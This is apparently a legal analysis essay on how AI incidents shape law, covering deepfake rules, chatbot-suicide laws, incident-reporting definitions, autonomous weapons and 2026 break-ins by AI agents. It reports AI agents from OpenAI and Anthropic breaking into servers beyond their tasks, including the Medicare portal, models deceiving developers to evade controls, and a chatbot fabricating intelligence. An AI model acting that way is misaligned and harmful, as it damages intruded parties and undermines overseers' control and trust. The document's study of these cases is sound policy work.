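A fairer method is to list every event of one kind and see which ones changed the law. Armed forces shot down or fatally damaged civil planes in 1955, 1973, 1983, 1988, 1996, 2014, 2020 and 2024, among other years. Only the 1983 attack led governments to add an article to the treaty on civil aviation. That is one in eight, and a complete list would lower the proportion.

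American courts decide enough cases for a more systematic test. Lindquist and Cross (2005) studied whether precedent limits the influence of federal appeal judges' ideology, starting with "cases of first impression", in which judges have no earlier decision on the point. International incidents are much rarer, and a similar study would have to choose them without regard to whether they later became famous.

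## AI incidents in national and European law, 2023 to 2026

AI law offers a test of the argument between Schauer and Rachlinski, because legislators and regulators wrote some of the new AI definitions after a particular event and others before any such event had happened. These definitions are all in national, state or European law, and none binds every country. But if enough countries copy a definition, it may end up in a treaty or in customary international law.

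### A cloned president

In late January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home from the state's presidential primary. On February 8, sixteen days after the primary, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, released a unanimous ruling on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling held that these restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

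The calls probably brought the FCC's ruling forward, but they seem to have had little effect on its content. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. Comments were due on January 16, a week before the primary, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The FCC had already said it thought the 1991 law covered AI voices. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms A.I.-Generated Robocall Voices Are “Artificial” under the TCPA* (2024) reports that several commenters asked the FCC to confirm this and none objected. The FCC's chairwoman proposed the ruling a week after the calls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) describes her proposal as "seemingly in response" to the calls and to comments from 26 state attorneys general.

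The FCC (2024) announced in a headline that it "makes" AI voices in robocalls illegal, but in the text below it described a ruling that "recognizes" them as artificial. "Recognizes", a verb that also appears in the 1984 article on shooting at airliners, is more accurate because an agency can interpret a statute but can't rewrite it.

The rule depends on whether the person called has agreed to such calls, not on whether the voice deceives anyone. It would not apply to a live impressionist who phoned voters with the same false advice, because the voice would not be artificial. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a different law for disguising the number they came from.

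### Fake nudes in American schools

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI app to turn social media photographs of her and her friends into realistic fake nudes, and spread the images on Snapchat. That month, classmates of Francesca Mani in New Jersey made similar images of her and other girls. According to TIME (2025), Berry's mother contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, which then drafted what became the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

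The printed record of a June 2024 hearing, Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025), supports part of this account. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, testified at the hearing that she had met Cruz's office two weeks before it. Cruz said that 14 senators, himself included, had introduced the bill the week before the hearing. That left only a few days to draft the bill and find sponsors, so either she had been in touch with the office before that meeting or the drafting had already begun. Cruz also described cases in six states. The law therefore looks like a response to a series of similar incidents, which fits the finding of DeLeo and colleagues that several events in succession are more likely to change policy than one.

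The TAKE IT DOWN Act's deadline most clearly reflects Berry's case. Snapchat left the images up for eight and a half months, until Senator Cruz's office intervened. The Act requires websites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The House passed the Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, nineteen months after the images of Berry appeared.

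The Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent. It calls a fake image a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Rogers (2026) stresses that the Act targets intimate images, not deepfakes in general. It does not cover everything that happened in Texas, because it does not ban the app that made the pictures. Nor does it make it an offence to create such a picture of an adult without sharing it or threatening to share it.

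### Grok and the European ban

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to alter ordinary photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 banned certain uses of AI in Article 5 but did not mention systems that make such images.

The link between Grok and the EU's ban is better documented in the official record than the link between the robocalls and the FCC's ruling. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to postpone and simplify it. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarises these amendments, and they do not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. Spain proposed a ban in January 2026 and says it did so because of the images Grok had made (La Moncloa, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual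 deepfakes*, 2026). In the middle of that month, the European Parliament announced that it would seek a ban (Eunews, 2026). Negotiators agreed on the wording on May 7, about four months after the scandal, and the ban has applied since December 2, 2026.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects governments' comments from February. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the idea of a ban, though Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding any prohibitions because they could delay the other amendments. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported the ban, pointed out that existing rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act mainly deal with how platforms spread these images.

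The original AI Act had taken more than three years, but the EU could act quickly this time because amendments that had to pass before August 2026 were already under negotiation when the scandal broke. Kingdon calls such an opportunity a policy window. The idea of banning "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, was not new either, since the British government had announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw them.

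The final text is in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble refers to the "widespread use" of such systems and does not name Grok. The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

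- making such material is the system's intended purpose, or
- such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, no significant technical change is needed to produce it, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second condition matters most for a general assistant like Grok, which nobody sells as a tool for undressing people. It is also the most open to dispute, because whether safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" depends on what other companies' safeguards can do at the time. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material, so producing it by accident is not a violation.

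The ban leaves out some of the images that led to it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, gives the example of a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The preamble excludes realistic images in which the intimate parts are covered, so the ban would probably not apply to a tool that made only pictures like that one. The legislators knew about the bikini pictures, so this isn't paradigm-case narrowing. They drew the line at exposed intimate parts partly to limit the interference with freedom of expression. The ban also goes beyond the scandal by covering audio and specialised apps.

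The American and European laws deal with the same kind of image, but each covers the part of the problem that was most visible in its own incident. In Texas, the families struggled for a long time with Snapchat, which hosted the pictures, and Congress wrote a rule for websites. In Europe, the company that ran the network also supplied the AI that made the pictures, and the EU wrote a rule for AI suppliers.

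Breaching the ban can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, UA.News reports. At that point, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines on what the ban covers were still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027.

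### Deaths linked to chatbots

Several families have blamed chatbots for a relative's suicide. In 2023 Belgian newspapers reported the death of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks, but no law followed from it. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for it with him. The governor signed it in October 2025.

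SB 243 was already more than two months old when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, so his death can't have prompted the bill, though people often link the two. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the lawsuit may have helped the bill through its last votes. New York had already adopted its own rules for AI companions in May 2025.

California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. This could cover a general assistant like the one Raine used, even though its maker does not sell it as a companion. The law's main duty follows the known cases much more closely than the definition does. An operator must have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, such as referring them to a crisis line. The duty does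 not extend to users whose delusions the chatbot encourages or who talk about attacking somebody else.

No court has decided whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death, because Character.AI agreed to settle with his mother in January 2026. The California law does not depend on the answer, because an operator breaks it by having no protocol, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### Definitions written in advance

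Other texts define an AI incident so that companies will know what to report when one happens. Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or
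- serious harm to property or the environment.

The drafters took much of this from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which also uses the term "serious incident" and has the same basic deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. That regulation also covers events that "might have led" to harm, as did the Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021, but the final Act leaves out these near misses.

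California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
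- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury, or
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by certain routes such as help with a biological weapon. Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. Some evidence supported that item, because researchers had already provoked such deception in laboratory tests.

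New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "safety incident" to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if no one was injured, as long as this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The governor signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought its definitions close to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

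The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published non-binding definitions in 2024. Its definition of an "AI incident" lists almost the same harms as the EU's, but mostly without the word "serious". It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so the term includes near misses.

| Text | Harm required | Link to the AI system | Time to report |
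|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Any of the four results above | Direct or indirect | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for deception of the developer | The event must result in or cause the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | 72 hours |
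| OECD, "AI incident" | Any injury, disruption, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Direct or indirect | None |
| OECD, "AI hazard" | None yet | Could plausibly lead to an incident | None |

In California, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In the EU, a provider must report as soon as it has established that a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely, and no later than a set number of days after it learned of the incident. A slow investigation therefore does not extend the EU deadline.

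Suppose a frontier model, given a routine programming task, breaks into another company's server and copies its customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not deceive its developer. In California this is not a critical safety incident, because there was no death or injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. New York's original text might well have made it reportable because the model acted without a user's request, but the amended text probably does not. It is an incident under the OECD's definition because copying the records violates people's privacy. If the developer had stopped the model at the last moment, it would have been a hazard instead.

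The EU's definition also seems to cover the theft, because data protection law protects a fundamental right. But the duty to report applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and of the most powerful general-purpose models. The amendments that introduced the deepfake ban also postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the duty applies in practice only to the general-purpose models. Their providers must report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

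Drafters who write a definition in advance can still base it on a paradigm case, because they can imagine one. The EU's reporting rules fit a faulty device that injures a patient, and California's fit a stolen or uncontrollable model that kills people. Neither set of rules fits a break-in that harms nobody, although that is a more ordinary event than the other two. Rachlinski would expect such a gap. The OECD avoided it by including hazards, but a duty to report hazards would share the main weakness of the nuclear accident treaty by relying on a forecast from the party with the most to lose from reporting.

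### Which definitions are spreading

The EU's list of harms has probably spread most widely. It appears with small changes in the OECD's definition. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 has similar categories for incidents that companies must report. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 also requires reports of serious incidents. The EU's wording may suit other legislatures because it describes results, such as a death or a power cut, that officials anywhere can recognise without knowing how a model works.

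New York's 2025 text largely repeated the definition of a safety incident and the 72-hour deadline from a California bill that California's governor had vetoed in 2024. New York then moved towards the law that California did adopt. Although this copying took place within one country, it may have wider effects, because most of the leading American developers are based in California and must follow its definition wherever their models are used.

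The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline may also be spreading. In February 2026 the British government said it would require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. A numerical deadline is easy for other countries to copy, whereas the FCC's ruling is of little use to them because it interprets two words in an American statute.

Countries can pass similar laws without copying each other. Britain announced its plan to ban nudification tools before the EU proposed its own ban, and both were reacting to the same apps. The EU's ban can also change what AI systems do abroad, even if no other country adopts it. It applies to any company that offers its system in Europe, and a company may find it cheaper to install the same safeguards everywhere. That would not show that other states consider themselves legally bound to forbid nudified images.

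If negotiators wanted a treaty definition of an AI incident now, the list that the EU and the OECD share would be the obvious starting point. The OECD had to change one part to make it usable outside Europe. The AI Act refers to obligations "under Union law" that protect fundamental rights, while the OECD's version refers to human rights and to obligations under "the applicable law". Governments can easily accept that wording because it leaves each country's own law in place, but it also means that the same act by the same AI system could be an incident in one country and not in another.

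## How states have answered AI intrusions and autonomous weapons

In 2026 AI agents carried out several break-ins that injured nobody, a kind of event that California's reporting law does not cover. One agent broke into an Australian government server. Australia complained to the company that ran the agent and promised a national law, but seems to have made no claim under international law. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer, and in November 2026 they agreed to draft an international instrument on them, without deciding whether it will be binding.

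### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. A few days later Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident involving its model Claude, which had already hacked three companies. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists these cases in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

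The Australian case has the fullest public record because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on November 23. In an internal test, OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened on June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia).

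OpenAI found the intrusion on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 to the warning. OpenAI emailed the warning to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. The government was slow too. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

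The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal. But Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the premier of New South Wales later said an OpenAI agent had got into a research database at his state's crime statistics office. An OpenAI executive told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had warned New South Wales within 48 hours because it now watches its models in real time during tests.

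Stone points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence that a victim needs. A government can examine its own servers after an intrusion, but it can't learn from them what instructions the agent had or which safeguards its developer had switched off. Britain had a similar problem in 1946, when Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay, and the ICJ let the victim rely more on inference.

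### A complaint to the company

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed Australia's extreme concern to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who acknowledged that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. On September 24 Albanese told the UN General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable and showed the need for standards. Three days earlier, Australia had joined more than twenty other countries in backing a call from Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*.

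Australia does not appear to have protested to the US government or alleged a breach of international law. Van Benthem wrote in early October that the year's incidents had so far been matters between companies, or between companies and governments.

Australia has obvious political reasons for its silence towards Washington, its closest military ally. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a former White House official, argues that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese entity. He adds that nothing suggests Washington ordered the intrusion. Australia's silence is therefore poor evidence that it thinks such intrusions are lawful, since silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction.

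Australian law gave the government little recourse against the company either. In September the government asked a taskforce to check whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and official sources thought it probably had not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The main federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which is hard to show if nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports.

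Australian officials have at least named this kind of event. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* reports that in October Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warned of new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing". The agency discussed hacking by foreign states separately.

### What the Australian review recommended

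The government also ordered a rapid review of the breach, which the prime minister's department ran with the country's cybersecurity and AI safety agencies. On November 10 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendations on reporting and criminal liability.

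- Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would include, among other things, cyber incidents involving agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend.
- Under recommendation 4, it should explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them.
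- Under recommendation 8, officials should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. They should also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Many news reports treated mandatory reporting as already decided. CNA reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), however, noted that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The stronger claim came from Albanese, who told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". He also promised a bill in 2027 and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI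 agents broke into a government website*.

Australia will therefore probably require companies to report such incidents, but it will do so through the promised bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. At present they decide for themselves whether to tell a government that one of their agents has broken into its systems.

It is still unclear what the duty would cover. Infobae notes that the government has not given a deadline or explained what counts as an out-of-control model. The term "misaligned behaviour" is open-ended, because it could cover anything a developer did not intend, from a rude answer or a wrong date to a break-in. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

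The breach has nevertheless influenced what Australia is considering. Unlike California's lawmakers, the Australian reviewers were responding to an actual intrusion, one that injured nobody and took no personal data. Even the EU's wider definition of a serious incident would be hard to apply to aggregate statistics. A reporting rule based on recommendations 3 and 4 could cover both the Medicare breach and failed attempts. This supports Rachlinski's argument that drafters learn from a real case what they would otherwise miss. The reviewers also avoided the narrowing that Schauer fears, since they recommended that reporting cover incidents "including but not limited to" the type they had just studied.

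The proposed offence would give companies a duty much like the due diligence international law expects of states. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If parliament adopts the offence, Australia could act against a foreign developer without accusing the developer's government. That may be easier politically, but Australia would not be stating what states owe one another.

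### Was Australia's sovereignty violated?

Van Benthem asks whether a state can unintentionally violate another state's sovereignty through an AI system. She assumes for the sake of argument that international law separately prohibits violating sovereignty by cyber means, which Britain disputes. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives two grounds for finding a violation: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping functions that only governments perform.

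If the US government had run the Medicare agent itself, the argument that it infringed Australia's territorial integrity would be weak. The Tallinn experts agreed that physical damage can infringe territorial integrity, and most thought that the loss of a system's functions can too, but they could not agree on anything less. The agent read internal files and left a small test file on the server, which falls well short of damage or loss of function. The argument that it interfered with government functions is not much stronger. Officials had to spend time investigating, and Stone could not find anyone who knew what this had cost, but there is no sign that the agent stopped Services Australia from doing its work. Copying non-public files also looks a lot like spying, which international law does not generally ban.

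The lack of intent would matter less, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not require intent in general but leave the question to each particular rule. Albania, for example, was responsible only because it knew about the mines, while Canada owed compensation for the Trail smelter's damage whether or not the smelter's owner intended it. Van Benthem looks for the elements of the sovereignty rule in the positions that governments have published on cyberspace. Those governments wrote mainly about operations that people had chosen to carry out, so a position may leave out intent only because nobody had considered operations that no one chose.

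### A private developer's agent

OpenAI, not the US government, ran the agent, so any claim against the United States would have to attribute the company's conduct to the state. A company's conduct is normally not attributed to its government. The Commission's articles make exceptions, for example when the company exercises governmental powers, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the act as its own. None of these fits a company testing its product. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ did not attribute to the United States all the acts of rebels it had armed, trained and paid. The court required effective control of the particular operations, which OpenAI itself did not have over its agent.

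Australia could instead argue that the United States failed in its own duty of due diligence. The argument has several weaknesses.

One is knowledge. There is no sign that the US government knew about the intrusion in June, when OpenAI had not noticed it either. OpenAI knew from August 11, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. By then the intrusion was over, and the United States could at most have made sure that Australia heard sooner.

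The harm was probably also too small to meet the threshold in Rule 6 of the manual, since Australia's ministers called it minor. The UN's norm 13(c) has no such threshold, but it is voluntary. The United States doubts that a general duty of due diligence exists.

The claim would be stronger after another intrusion. Since the summer of 2026, every government has known that agents in testing can break into other people's systems. If the same thing happened in 2027 and did serious damage, a victim could argue that the United States should have foreseen it and made developers monitor their tests. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, which emphasizes how states regulate private companies, would support that argument.

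An American lawyer would reply that knowing of a general danger is not the same as knowing of a particular attack. That reply is persuasive under the 1949 test, because the ICJ found that Albania knew of an actual minefield, but less so under a standard of constructive knowledge, especially if OpenAI's own staff warned of the danger. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that employees had raised concerns about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the company ignored them. A regulator could have learned this by asking.

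### When the agent belongs to a state

In Van Benthem's most worrying example, a state uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Attribution would be much simpler here than for OpenAI's agent, because the acts of a state's armed forces and agencies count as the state's own, even when officials exceed their orders. A government could hardly escape responsibility by blaming the software it had chosen to run.

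The victim might not know that the operation was unintended. Alpert notes that Australia had weeks to investigate the Medicare breach, while leaders in a more serious crisis may have minutes to decide whether to respond. This uncertainty matters most if the operation does enough damage to look like an armed attack. The ICJ has suggested that intent can be relevant to whether an operation is an armed attack. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, it looked for evidence that a mine had been laid with the specific intention of harming American ships, and found none. But it did not explain whether every armed attack requires such an intention, and a government under attack will seldom have evidence of intent before it must decide how to respond.

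According to Alpert, an AI-generated intelligence assessment almost led to a clash in September 2026. The US military was preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East that it believed was carrying parts of a Chinese nuclear weapon when officials discovered that a chatbot had made up the information.

That month the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November. Either government could use it to tell the other quickly that an intrusion was a malfunction. A message could also serve as notice, so that the state receiving it could no longer plead ignorance. But the channel will have little effect on the law if the messages stay secret. The *Caroline* letters became a reference point because others could read and quote them. If two governments settle AI incidents in secret, they may develop a shared idea of what is acceptable, but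 other states will not be able to rely on it.

### The drone in Libya

The first incident involving an autonomous weapon may have occurred in Libya in 2020, when forces of the internationally recognised government pursued the retreating troops of General Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops' convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. The panel said the systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

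The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not document a particular attack in which the drone chose its own target, or name anyone the drone had killed. Newspapers nevertheless soon reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer's chief executive denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

It is hard to tell from wreckage whether a drone was operating autonomously, because the same drone may fly under remote control in the morning and on its own in the afternoon. The difference is in its software settings and the operator's records. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts their radio link. An investigator who finds the remains of one can seldom tell whether a soldier picked the target. The victims' government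 can't tell either, so it usually has no basis for a complaint about autonomy, and little can be inferred from its silence.

The panel's task was to monitor the UN arms embargo on Libya, and it treated the arrival of the Kargu-2 as a breach of that embargo, just as a delivery of ordinary rifles would have been. The incident therefore added nothing to the law on autonomy, although campaigners and journalists still mention it when they argue that autonomous weapons already exist.

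### A definition older than the incident

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. The talks began in 2014, six years before the fighting in Libya that the panel described. By 2025 the experts' draft text had a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as, in substance, a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

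This wording predates the Libya incident. In 2012 the US Defense Department defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The test applied to Stuxnet also existed before that incident.

The working description does not make clear whether some common weapons are covered. If a soldier chooses a tank on a screen and the drone follows it on its own for the last ten seconds, a human has selected the target, so the drone is probably not covered. If the soldier only marks a square kilometre and tells the drone to attack any tank inside it, the drone probably is covered. Systems that suggest a target and attack unless somebody objects within a few seconds fall between these cases. An agreed incident could help to answer whether an operator who watches and does nothing has "intervened".

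Some governments have wanted a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons. In 2018 China listed five basic features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its abilities by itself. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not call off, so a ban based on that definition would require armies to give up very little. The definition would probably exclude the Kargu-2, because its maker advertises an option to abort an attack.

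### The Geneva mandate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At their seventh review conference that November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead agreed that a group of governmental experts should draft an instrument within two years, Anews reports. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

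Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The two assessments are compatible, because after more than ten years of discussion governments have agreed for the first time to produce a text, but have postponed the question they disagree on most.

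The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. This gives the states with the most advanced weapons a reason to take part, but it also lets any of them block text that would require it to change what it already does. Consensus will also be required in 2028, when the members have to decide what to do with the experts' draft. If they can't agree on a protocol, they may settle for a declaration, which would be soft law.

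Other governments could then negotiate outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly votes by majority, so no single state could stop it from opening talks. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW also went outside it to negotiate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have clear definitions and more than a hundred members, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

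CCW members have also acted before a disaster. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used one widely in battle. Blinding lasers were an easier case than autonomous weapons, because they were a single kind of weapon that few armies thought they needed. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and several armies now consider it essential against jamming.

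### Open and blocked routes

The main obstacle for intrusions by AI agents is that a private company runs the agent. For autonomous weapons, the obstacle is usually the difficulty of establishing the facts, and in the Geneva talks it is the consensus rule.

| Route | Intrusions by AI agents | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal's award | Blocked for now, because a private developer's act is hard to attribute to a state | Blocked for now, because a claimant could seldom prove that the weapon chose its target |
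| Diplomatic letters | Open, but Australia addressed its complaint to OpenAI | Open, but a government would first have to establish the facts |
| Silence | Weak evidence, since the states where developers are based have not claimed a right to such intrusions | Weak evidence, since other states often can't tell that a weapon was autonomous |
| Treaty after a disaster | No intrusion so far has done enough damage | Talks are under way without a disaster, subject to consensus |
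| Claim under an existing treaty | Mostly blocked, because the main cybercrime treaty covers intentional access | Open under the laws of war, but mainly for harm to civilians, however the weapon chose them |
| Expert manual | Open | Open |
| Professional condemnation | Partly open, since developers have apologised but set their own standards | Used since at least 2015, when thousands of researchers called for a ban |

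The cybercrime treaty in the table is the 2001 Budapest Convention, which both Australia and the United States have joined. It requires members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers. Like Australian criminal law, this requirement doesn't cover a break-in by an AI agent that nobody intended. Governments could close the gap with a protocol that covers failure to take reasonable precautions, much like Australia's recommendation 8, but nobody has proposed one yet.

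An expert manual is probably the quickest way to an international text on agent intrusions. Experts do not need a government's consent to write that a state must investigate when it learns that a developer's agent has entered foreign networks, and the third Tallinn Manual is still in preparation. But governments have taken no legal position on these incidents, just as they had taken none on Stuxnet when the first manual discussed it. Australia could give the experts a position to cite by stating whether it thinks the United States owed it anything after June 18. Australia has the dates, OpenAI's admission and a public record, which is more than Britain had when it sued Albania.

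## Drafting AI red lines with early incidents in view

If governments negotiate a red line against break-ins by AI agents, they will have to decide how closely to base its definition on the Medicare breach. A definition that follows the breach closely would be easy to understand, but it may not cover the next break-in if that one happens differently. Campaigners and lawyers disagree about whether to settle such definitions before serious incidents happen or wait for cases to compare.

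### The case for codifying first

The best-known attempt to act early is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes an organiser, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who said the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent risks that may be irreversible. *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, supports this approach by citing the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing effective measures.

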